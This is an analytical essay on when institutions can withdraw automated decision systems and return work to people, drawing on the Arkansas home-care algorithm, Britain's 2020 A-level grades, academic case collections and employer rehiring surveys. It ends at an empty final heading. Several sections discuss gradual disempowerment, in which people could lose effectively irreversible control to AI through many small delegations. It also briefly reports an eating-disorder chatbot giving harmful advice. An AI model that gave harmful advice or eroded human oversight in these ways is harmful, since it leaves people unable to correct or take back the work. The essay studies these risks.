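# What made it possible to reverse automation: triggers, retained staff, legal force and cost

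## What counts as reversing automation

Reversing automation means withdrawing an automated system and returning all or a large part of its work to people. Governments, companies and charities have all withdrawn automated systems, usually after complaints, and in some cases people took over the work again. Most of these systems are automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes a decision staff used to make, such as how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. The software ranges from hand-written rules to machine learning.

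An agency can delegate a decision to software in stages. Arkansas did so in two stages in a home-care programme under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2013, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas's *ARChoices*, a state nurse visited each applicant, asked some 30 questions and set the weekly hours of care. From 2013 the nurse used a questionnaire of more than 280 questions but still set the hours. From 2016 the nurse asked the same questions, and an algorithm set the hours by sorting each person into one of 23 groups. Returning to the system of either 2012 or 2015 would count as a reversal, because the definition depends on who decides the outcome, and in both years the nurse did.

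### Reversal and its near neighbours

Britain's A-level grades of 2020 are a very clear example of reversing automation. An algorithm had adjusted the results of these school-leaving exams, on which university places depend. After protests, the exam boards rescinded every grade the algorithm had assigned and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024). Many of the cases that newspapers report as the scrapping of an algorithm fall short of a full reversal like this.

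Suspension switches a system off temporarily and leaves open who does the work afterwards. In August 2020 the British Home Office stopped using its "streaming tool", which sorted visa applications, after campaigners began a legal challenge. Despite its headline, UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) quotes a letter in which the government promised only to stop using the tool "pending a redesign". According to Euronews (2020), the Home Office meant to finish that redesign by 30 October, twelve weeks after the switch-off.

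Repair changes a faulty system and keeps the work automated. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants. The company removed facial analysis from its algorithm and continued screening. Replacement substitutes a different system. In 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, nurses working for the contractor Optum began assessing people for the Arkansas home-care programme with a different standard tool, of up to about 400 questions, to help determine who was eligible. Repair and replacement can be hard to tell apart. When the health-software company Epic overhauled its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the second version had entirely different inputs and a different target, but Johnson and colleagues still classify the change as repair. The distinction matters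 little here because neither repair nor replacement returns the work to people.

Cancelling a system before it is used is a separate case. Missouri proposed an algorithm for allocating home care and dropped it before it took effect, after legal-aid groups and outside researchers had worked with nurses to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. No work had yet moved to the algorithm, so a cancellation like this cannot show that an office is able to resume a job it has given up, though it may show that critics can block a system.

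Researchers mostly use the term "abandonment", which is wider than reversal. Johnson and colleagues define it as a decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its harms; Chappidi and Singh count decisions to stop building or using a system for any reason. Both definitions include cancellations, and neither depends on who does the work afterwards. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff and shortly afterwards withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, when activists publicised the harmful advice it gave. That was an abandonment, but it would have been a reversal only if people had gone back to answering the calls.

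A system reported as withdrawn may also have been stopped only for a time or only in one place. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme called Safe City but appointed a new board to oversee it years later. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh encountered such cases when they searched a public database of AI incidents for responses such as "suspension", "termination" or "withdrawal". They found 143 entries and excluded 52 after closer reading, some because they did not concern an AI system and others because the owner had only updated the system or had brought it back.

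### The four steps of a reversal

A reversal is easier to study as four separate achievements, which often fall to different people:

1. Noticing: someone finds out that the system is failing and can make the case to others.
2. Stopping: someone with authority over the system decides to end its use.
3. Substitution: people do the work another way, at the volume and speed required.
4. Redress: the institution puts right the people whom its past decisions wronged, by correcting the decision, restoring the benefit or paying compensation.

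Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns they studied into six phases, four before the decision and only one after it. The division above covers the aftermath more fully because many cases that look like successes on the day of the decision later fail.

Some automated systems keep running after their failings become public. Jordan uses an algorithm called Takaful to decide which poor households receive cash transfers. Critics published its failings, officials declined to release the poverty indicators it relies on, and it was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024.

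Arkansas got further towards reversing automation. People on the home-care programme quickly noticed the new algorithm because their hours of care fell, and nobody in the state government could tell one of them why. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. On 14 May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ordered the state to stop using the formula, which by then governed the care of about 8,000 people, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. He ruled only that the state had given too little public notice before adopting the formula, and the ban was to last only until the state adopted the rules properly. Within the week the state got an emergency rule through a legislative committee, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

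Nurses had set the hours until 2016 and were still visiting applicants, so they should have been easy to substitute for the algorithm. But in June an official of the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses use their discretion in allocating hours. Legal Aid had argued that it could, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Later that month the court ordered the state to publish how many people it had "failed or refused to reassess" in each month since February 2017, according to a copy of the order on the Arkansas Department of Human Services website. The wording suggests that neither the algorithm nor a nurse was allocating hours for some people. The judge's order had in effect suspended the algorithm until September, when, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, legislators cleared rules that would let the state use it again.

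Johnson and colleagues nonetheless list the Arkansas algorithm as abandoned, and they are also right, because the state retired it about three years after its introduction. Whether the case counts as a reversal depends on when one assesses it and which step one considers. Little was achieved at the fourth step. A settlement paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others whose care the state had cut in the same way received no compensation.

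In most cases where an institution withdrew a system already in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that it had reviewed the system's past decisions. Employers did not rescreen the applicants their software had rejected. Oregon dropped a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment but did not reopen the investigations it had closed. Idaho was one of the exceptions, because a legal settlement there guaranteed that people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets. The A-level case was another exception, and an unusual one, because issuing the teachers' grades both redid the work and corrected the wrong.

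### Five candidate conditions

Five circumstances come up repeatedly as possible explanations for the difference between these outcomes. Each is an enabling condition, meaning that it made a reversal possible or quicker, whether or not it was the reason for the reversal.

- A visible trigger is an event that puts reversal on the agenda, such as a press exposure, a mass complaint or a lawsuit. It serves noticing, and it helps with stopping when those in charge are embarrassed enough to act.
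- Legal force means a court order, statute or regulator's ban that obliges the owner to act. It serves stopping, and sometimes redress. The Arkansas case is a reminder that law can also get in the way of substitution.
- Retained staff are people who still know the work and whom the institution still employs or can quickly get back. They serve substitution.
- Manual procedures and records are the instructions, forms and case files with which people can do the job. They serve substitution, and redress as well, since nobody can correct a decision without knowing what it was and on what facts it rested.
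- Modest cost serves stopping and substitution. It covers sunk cost, the money already spent that no decision can recover, and switching cost, which is what it would still take to leave the system and run an alternative.

A fallback is the staff, procedures, records and equipment that can do the job without the automated system. How much work the fallback must do depends on the system's embeddedness, which is how much other systems, offices and routines rely on it. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms inside a bureaucracy. When courts struck down algorithms that assessed people for benefits, officials had to improvise a new process, which could mean training human assessors.

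### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The term "enabling condition" does not specify how strongly a condition is connected to an outcome. An outcome cannot occur without a necessary condition, and a sufficient condition guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life, and birth within the sound of Bow Bells as both necessary and sufficient, by the traditional definition, for being a Cockney. Just as water is not sufficient for human life, a staff that remembers the work is not sufficient to reverse automation, since in Arkansas the algorithm came back even though the nurses were there.

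Many conditions that are neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome still matter because they make it more likely. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), an article on method in political science, gives the example of a foreign military threat, which may make a revolution more probable without necessarily causing one. Testing such a claim means comparing how often the outcome follows when the condition is present and when it is absent.

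Successful reversals alone cannot supply that comparison. In an invented example, 20 institutions reversed an automated system and 80 tried and failed. Of the 20 that succeeded, 18 had kept their old staff. If 72 of the failures had also kept theirs, the success rate was 20 per cent both with staff (18 of 90) and without (2 of 10), so keeping staff made no difference. If only 8 of the failures had kept theirs, the rate was 69 per cent with staff (18 of 26) and under 3 per cent without (2 of 74). Data on the 20 successes alone would not show which case was true.

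Social scientists have made this mistake with real data. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim that repressing organised labour helps poor countries to grow. Its supporters had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast and kept their unions weak or under control. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set the figure was 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative. Geddes argued that the five success stories could not support the theory, because governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. She did not claim to have refuted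 it, since a fuller analysis with other variables might have supported it.

Successful reversals can show that a condition is not necessary. If a single institution reversed automation after losing all its experienced staff, that would prove that retained staff are not necessary, which no number of failures could prove. But learning whether a condition is sufficient, or even helpful, requires cases in which it was present and the reversal failed. It is also better to ask about each step of a reversal separately. Retained staff might be close to indispensable for substitution but contribute nothing to noticing, and an institution that has lost them might still manage with good manuals and time to train.

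The visible trigger needs extra caution because nearly every recorded reversal will have had one. Incident databases and case studies draw on press reports, court papers and public complaints, so they omit systems that fail without anyone noticing and systems that an office quietly drops for its own reasons.

### Why it matters whether delegation can be undone

These cases now matter beyond exam grades and care hours because of a hypothesis called gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small delegations to AI, with no single takeover. In its main statement, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these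 systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In their account, both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the labour and thought. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when economic power buys political influence, and the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human control. Other authors have published versions of the idea. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

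If institutions can take work back when delegation goes wrong, many small delegations need not add up to an irreversible loss, because some will be undone along the way. This is less reassuring if delegation itself weakens the conditions that make reversal possible. Deskilling, the loss of an ability that a person or organisation no longer practises, would make the work harder to take back. A shifting baseline, the habit of judging the present against the recent past so that a slow change never looks large, would make problems harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues add a difficulty that the recorded cases hardly address. The drift they describe could continue while every individual AI system does exactly what its owner asked, so there would be no failure to prompt a reversal.

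## Three views of what past reversals show

Writers on AI draw different lessons from cases where institutions have withdrawn automated systems. Some take these cases as evidence that societies correct their mistakes. Others think the corrections relied on circumstances that further delegation will remove. A third group thinks an institution's own choices about what to spend and what to let depend on a system determine whether it can go back. They could all agree on every fact about Arkansas or the A-level grades and still disagree about why reversal was possible there, and so about whether it will be possible again. Most of them are writing about AI in general, so applying their arguments to returning work to people usually requires an extra premise.

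### Correction works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a widely read case for optimism in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. AI may transform society, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Applied to automated systems that go wrong, their argument runs roughly as follows:

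1. Where mistakes are costly, institutions adopt AI slowly.
2. Slow adoption gives people time to discover failures and adapt.
3. Organisations that deploy failing systems pay for it in lost business, liability or regulation.
4. Therefore institutions will fix or withdraw harmful systems before they have ceded too much control.

In support of the first premise, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that may arise. Adoption can be slow even where safety is not at stake. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings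 around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures date from early in the technology's spread and don't show how fast institutions are adopting it now.

The review of predictive software shows that institutions were slow to adopt advanced methods, but not that they were slow to delegate decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that these applications have proliferated. An institution willing to use simple software can hand over an important decision quickly. The Arkansas formula, for example, governed the care of thousands of people within about two years.

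Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that failure is costly comes from self-driving cars. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Waymo, the most cautious of the companies they compare, leads the market. They expect the same pressure elsewhere to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. But this check works only if the organisation that deploys the system suffers from its errors. In Arkansas, the people who lost hours of care suffered instead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point and cite meatpacking and mining as industries where firms neglected safety until regulation made them pay for the consequences.

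They conclude that institutions "fix or withdraw" systems that fail, but most of their examples are fixes. Cruise lost to a safer automated driver. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, led to circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, but the trading stayed automated. Epic repaired its sepsis model, which had missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. These cases support the claim that institutions correct failures, but none of them involved giving the work back to people. Better evidence of work returning to people would have to come from collections of withdrawn systems, such as the 24 that owners had abandoned among the 40 contested algorithms Johnson and colleagues studied.

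*AI as Normal Technology* mentions reversibility as a design technique: engineers can build software so that people can undo its actions. Undoing an action, such as a mistaken payment, is much easier than withdrawing the system that took it. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy proposals on resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient system need not return to its earlier state so long as it protects its core values and functions. By this definition, a welfare office that replaced every failed algorithm with a better one could be resilient even if no caseworker ever decided a claim again. Resilience and reversibility are therefore separate goals, and achieving one is weak evidence of achieving the other.

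The later defences narrow the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate its core, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it and that deployment offers many points to intervene. They regret not making clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, and they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. In a further essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that software companies and security researchers responded to the computer worms of the early internet with better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. They add that the transition was painful. They also call the American government's efforts to build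 resilience against AI "underwhelming", which means that part of the capacity for correction they describe does not yet exist.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the first premise, arguing that advanced AI would not be slow to spread. In November 2025, members of that group and the two Princeton authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that industries will hand over tasks gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. On both views, slow adoption is therefore reassuring only until strong AGI arrives, and the two sides disagree about when that will be.

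### Delegation removes what reversal needs

Kulveit and colleagues' point that institutions have depended on human labour suggests a less comforting reading of past reversals. The institutions could return work to people because they still employed people for other reasons, and they may not do so for much longer. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, develops the idea into an explicit argument that recovery would become impossible:

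1. Institutions delegate because human deliberation is slow and expensive compared with software.
2. Delegation weakens the people and offices that could do the work or challenge the system.
3. Weakened institutions delegate more.
4. Past a certain point, rebuilding human capacity costs more than an institution will rationally spend.
5. Therefore wide delegation becomes irreversible, even though people keep their votes and their formal authority.

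Policy myopia, the habit of focusing on visible crises and neglecting slow structural risks, drives the process. AI systems that select information to hold attention make each crisis seem more urgent, so agencies move money and analysts to emergencies. An economist who could forecast a systemic risk leaves because crises keep interrupting the work. After enough of these cycles, the agency can no longer plan ahead even if it wants to. Sahoo calls this a "capacity cascade". Every institution is responding sensibly to its own incentives, so the cascade requires no malice or sudden leap in what AI can do.

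As evidence, Sahoo compares American federal spending on prevention, such as infrastructure research and preparedness, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. By Sahoo's count, this spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo gives these sums as about 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the total budget in 2007 would then have been only about $175 billion. Even if the dollar figures are sound, they show only that money diverted in an emergency may not come back. They do not cover work that an agency gave to software, so they do not test the second premise, the link between delegation and lost capacity.

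Sahoo calls the point of no return the reversibility threshold. An institution can rebuild its expertise through its normal processes until it reaches this threshold. After that, rebuilding would take an investment so large and sustained that the institution would rationally decline to make it. The threshold would shift with the pace of AI progress, the depth of delegation and which parts of the institution had lost capacity. Sahoo does not measure it for any institution and leaves its location as a question for research. A simulation in the same paper places it 15 to 20 years away, but the estimate ranges from 8 to 50 years depending on the assumed rates of decay.

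Sahoo argues that the threshold's existence does not depend on the chosen numbers, because every version of the simulation reaches one. But the simulation assumes the irreversibility it would need to demonstrate. In the paper's equation for human capacity, delegation and disuse reduce capacity, and there is no term for hiring, retraining or relearning to restore it.

A more original argument in the paper is that formal channels of objection can speed up delegation, which Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering". Suppose an agency sets up a public register in which people can challenge automated decisions. The register makes the agency look responsive, so it can more easily justify delegating further. People see their objections listed and reviewed, but don't notice that the reviewers are AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. Sahoo gives no example of a real register that worked this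 way. The Arkansas lawsuit is a partial parallel. It stopped the formula for a time, but the judge ruled only on public notice, so the state could bring the formula back on firmer legal ground. A channel of objection can evidently slow delegation as well as speed it up, and which effect dominates probably depends on how often objections succeed and whether they address the substance of a decision.

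*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's influence, and the loss of any realistic means of restoring it. The paper calls for evidence of each step, because people who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By the same reasoning, past reversals do not refute Sahoo's argument that capacity decays with use of the system, since that argument implies that early reversals will often succeed. An institution that took work back after long and deep delegation would be evidence against it.

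### Reversibility is a choice

If reversal fails because staff and alternatives disappear, an institution could decide to keep them. One proposal in this spirit is "algorithmic resignation", from Bhatt and Sargeant. As Chappidi and Singh describe it, this is a form of governance in which an organisation could intentionally decommission a deployed algorithm under certain conditions. Withdrawal becomes one of the ordinary ways of managing a system, available without a scandal or a court order. Together with similar proposals, it supports this argument:

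1. Institutions can decide in advance when they would withdraw a system.
2. They can limit how many other systems and offices come to depend on it.
3. They can pay for a fallback of people, records and procedures.
4. Therefore whether they can reverse a delegation depends largely on what they do before anything goes wrong.

Algorithmic resignation supplies only the first premise, since decommissioning a system does not determine who does the work afterwards. Sahoo's main argument is pessimistic, but Sahoo makes some of the most detailed proposals for the other two. The constitution would protect the budgets of bodies concerned with prevention, so that only a supermajority could change them and a crisis could not drain them. People would keep making some high-impact decisions even where AI decided better, because an institution that stops deliberating loses the ability to do it. To limit dependence,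 Sahoo would restrict political spending by companies and financial flows between sectors, so that a loss of human influence in one area did not spread to the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to limit dependence, though for security reasons. When many applications rely on one AI model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They recommend borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as duplicating critical components and making systems default to a safe state when they malfunction. These measures keep an automated service running or stop it safely, but an office that wanted to do without the service would still need people who could do the work.

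The obvious difficulty is cost. Sahoo describes the proposals as deliberate inefficiency, and if institutions rationally eliminate human judgement because it is expensive, few will volunteer to pay for staff they rarely use. Competition makes this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when a person has to approve every AI decision, usually either the person starts approving them without scrutiny or the organisation loses out to a less safe competitor. Sahoo proposes constitutional rules that bind everyone, but a legislature would have to adopt them while it still had the capacity and the will. So keeping a fallback may be a choice that a whole society can make but a single firm within it hardly can.

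Past reversals support this view less than they seem to. Nurses in Arkansas were still visiting applicants because the formula needed the answers they collected. Exam boards could turn to teachers' assessments because schools had never automated teaching. In both cases the fallback was a by-product of other work, and nobody had paid to maintain it in case the algorithm failed. The cases show how useful a fallback is, but little about whether institutions will keep one on purpose, or whether staff held in reserve would perform as well as staff already doing related work.

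### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to five questions, and past cases bear on all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether failures stay visible depends on how easily people can trace a harm to its source. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Sahoo expects the harms to become harder to see, and suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, with a falling rate as a warning sign. But the rate would also fall if the recommendations improved, so both optimists and pessimists could cite it as evidence. Only an independent check on the quality of the decisions would show who was right. Those who regard reversibility as a choice would build such checks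 in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some of them, including compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

The optimistic argument relies on regulators who can revoke a licence, as they did with Cruise. Revoking a licence stops a system, but it does not oblige anyone to put people back in charge, and in Arkansas a federal official objected to doing so. Sahoo expects legal powers to survive on paper after officials have lost the expertise to use them. Writing the human role into law beforehand would create the missing obligation and might delay the loss of expertise. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, both camps agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including government decision-making, but they do not say how a court would enforce this.

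Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI by specifying tasks, monitoring systems and auditing results. This keeps people employed near the work, but someone who monitors a task may gradually lose the ability to do it. If skill fades within a few years and is slow to relearn, their optimism about control gives little reason to be optimistic about reversal. But Sahoo's second premise is much weaker than it looks if people keep their skills for decades or recover them after brief retraining.

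Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require a fallback to exist, because they count repair as correction. Sahoo argues that fallbacks disappear as institutions cut what they no longer use. The third view is that fallbacks exist where someone has paid for them. The useful comparison is between institutions that had a fallback by accident, those that maintained one deliberately and those that had none.

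Slow adoption would give institutions time to change their minds before an automated system became embedded, but would help much less afterwards. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives air traffic control as an example of slow institutional change. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by failing to modernise are now plain. The same inertia that delays a new system would also protect it once other offices had come to rely on it. Sahoo adds that faster automated rivals would make it harder to go back. Limiting dependence from the start is meant to make reversal easier, but it means giving up some of the savings that made delegation attractive.

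## What comparative studies and surveys found

The three views rest largely on examples that their supporters chose. Three research teams have gathered larger collections of withdrawn or contested algorithms and looked for patterns in them. Several companies have surveyed employers that cut jobs because of AI and later hired again. The academic studies are much more informative about how critics get a system stopped than about who does the work afterwards. The business surveys cover staff, but their published results don't show whether the employers that rehired people also switched the AI off.

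### Why public bodies stopped using algorithms

Between February and September 2020, the Data Justice Lab, which studies how data systems affect people, asked experts in several countries for examples of government algorithms that had been paused or cancelled. It also searched news reports and official documents. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists the 61 systems the lab found, 33 of them in North America. It also includes longer case studies of 12 systems in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, for which the researchers interviewed 23 people.

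Public bodies had put 31 of the 61 systems into regular use before stopping them. They cancelled nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 entries are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, although Redden and colleagues caution that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers. Stopping a system did not always return work to people, because some systems, such as facial recognition that scanned crowds, did jobs that no officer had done by hand.

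Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so their categories overlap. The ten categories have 147 entries for the 61 systems, or about 2.4 per system. Doubts within government about whether a system did what its designers intended contributed to 31 decisions (a separate count from the 31 systems stopped after use). Civil society criticism or protest contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Nine of those 19 were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination came next with 13, followed by critical government reviews with 12.

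None of the ten categories concerns staff, records or any other fallback, so the table would not distinguish an agency that still employed its old caseworkers from one that had to recruit new ones. The table is good evidence of why officials wanted to stop, but it provides little evidence of what made stopping feasible. It cannot be used to test three of the five candidate conditions: retained staff, manual procedures and modest cost.

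The table is more useful for testing the visible trigger. Of the 31 systems stopped after use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Fourteen had no recorded media criticism, which suggests that systems can be stopped without press exposure, though the researchers may have missed some coverage. Exposure was also not enough to stop every system quickly. Australia's automated system for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

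### What makes a withdrawal fast or slow

Redden and colleagues collected only systems that had stopped. Johnson and colleagues also included campaigns that had failed to stop an algorithm: of the 40 algorithms they studied, owners had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. They divide the campaigns into six phases. Outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or does harm (discovery). Critics then gather evidence (diagnosis), publicise it (dissemination) and argue with the owner (dialogue). The owner or a higher authority decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone (decision). The last phase, death, covers the aftermath, including any redress. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

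Pittsburgh is one of their examples. In February 2017, without telling the public, the city began a pilot that predicted where crime would occur. People discovered it 20 months later, in October 2018, when the university researchers involved published a paper. Students filed public records requests. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, they started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot had ended, and in September, almost two years after the pilot was discovered, the council permanently banned predictive policing.

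Johnson and colleagues also identify seven factors that affected whether and how quickly an algorithm fell:

- whether the people affected are its users, who know it is there, or its subjects, who may not
- what the owner wants it for, which they call its value proposition
- how many other systems and practices depend on it
- whether the owner gave public notice of it
- whether outsiders can get access to test it
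- how visible the criticism is
- whether lawmakers and regulators are willing to act

The researchers identified these seven factors mainly by comparing algorithms that owners abandoned within days with others that took months or years to abandon. The evidence that the factors explain how quickly owners abandoned an algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they explain whether abandoning it succeeded. Six of the factors concern noticing a problem or getting someone to stop the system. Only dependence on the algorithm, or embeddedness, directly concerns replacing it.

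Removing an embedded algorithm, such as one that allocates benefits, sets off changes in whatever relies on it, which Johnson and colleagues call a domino effect. Nothing comparable depended on Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, and the charity announced it would shut the chatbot down two days after an activist's screenshots of its advice spread online. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners keep dependencies few and budget for a back-up plan. People who regard reversibility as a choice would give similar advice.

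The contrast between chatbots and benefits algorithms is weakened as evidence for embeddedness because chatbots are both stand-alone products and consumer products whose users can see the harm and post about it. Either factor could explain why they are withdrawn quickly. Stopping a system can also be quick because nobody plans to replace it. Tessa was easy to close because the charity did not have to do the chatbot's work another way.

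An owner's reasons for automating may matter as much as its ability to reverse the change. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners valued software because they thought staff had "too much empathy" to cut care hours or raise rents. Such an owner has reason to resist returning the decision to those staff, even if experienced people are available. Even so, owners chose to end most of the abandoned algorithms in the collection. Withdrawals forced by courts or regulators took much longer, often several years.

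They count an algorithm as abandoned if it was dropped in at least one place, which makes their total of 24 generous. PredPol, a predictive policing product, qualifies even though it had contracts with dozens of American cities when some dropped it. The total also doesn't measure redress, and most owners did not reverse the algorithm's past decisions.

### The reasons insiders give

Both studies rely heavily on public criticism, so they may overstate its importance. Chappidi and Singh compared public cases with accounts from people who build AI systems and found very different reasons in the two.

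They kept 91 public cases from the incident database, 77 of which involved systems already deployed. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 and resource constraints to only four. They then surveyed practitioners, 28 of whom had relevant experience. These practitioners described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Development problems, such as a lack of reliable data for checking the system's answers, were a factor in 14 of the 17. Organisational reasons, such as changing priorities, were a factor in nine, as were resource constraints, such as a lack of money or expertise. Ethical concerns were a factor in three and legal concerns in one.

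The difference probably reflects where each set of cases came from. A database of harmful incidents will contain many ethical complaints, and journalists seldom see an organisation's budget. Chappidi and Singh give the example of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University that critics accused of spreading misinformation. In a public statement about the withdrawal, a university spokesperson mentioned only maintenance costs. Cost may therefore influence a larger share of withdrawals than four in 91.

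The survey is too small to show how often institutions reverse automation, and it offers almost no evidence of why they do. It does offer useful evidence of why teams don't finish building AI systems. Organisations had abandoned 12 of the 17 systems and continued with the other five. Only one of the abandoned systems had been deployed, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, and the practitioner said the organisation might return to it with "better employee bandwidth". In three of the 17 cases, respondents said that buying a system was cheaper or easier than building one, which is a reason to change supplier rather than to give work back to people.

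The three academic studies overlap in their sources or cases, so where they agree, their agreement is also weaker evidence than if the studies were independent. Chappidi and Singh drew their public cases from a database that Johnson and colleagues had also searched. Johnson and colleagues' collection overlaps with Redden and colleagues', since both include PredPol in Los Angeles, a Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud and a New Zealand proposal to predict child abuse.

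### Rehiring after AI job cuts

Most figures on rehiring come from companies that sell services to employers. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire, reports in *The AI hiring paradox* that three in ten employers cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back. Fortune (2026) dates the research to April 2026, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives the exact figure as 29 per cent. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers a similar Robert Half survey in Canada and a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software.

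Employers pay Careerminds, an outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off. *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (IBTimes UK) and *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* (Dexter Tilo, Human Resources Director) report the firm's results. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, published a survey of customer service leaders alongside a forecast. The table gives only what these companies measured.

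| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, April 2026 | About 2,000 hiring managers | Employers that cut roles after adopting AI and later restored them | 29% |
| Robert Half in Canada, from Canadian HR Reporter | 1,365 hiring managers | Among managers who had cut roles, those who restored the same or very similar ones | 34% |
| Careerminds, from IBTimes UK | 600 human resources leaders | Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, those that had refilled at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
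| Orgvue, 2025, from Canadian HR Reporter | Over 1,000 senior business leaders | Among leaders who had cut jobs because of AI, those who called it the wrong decision | 55% |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | Leaders who had reduced staffing because of AI | 20% |

The forecasts are easy to confuse with these results, particularly because three of them give a figure of about half. Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would drop those plans by 2027. Those cuts had not yet happened, so that forecast is not about rehiring. The research firm Forrester, according to TechSpot, predicted that roughly half of the layoffs attributed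 to AI would be quietly reversed, with most companies turning to cheaper labour abroad. TechSpot wrote in its subheading that studies "find" up to 50 per cent of companies rehiring or regretting their cuts, but that figure matches the forecasts and none of the measurements in the article.

### Why the percentages disagree

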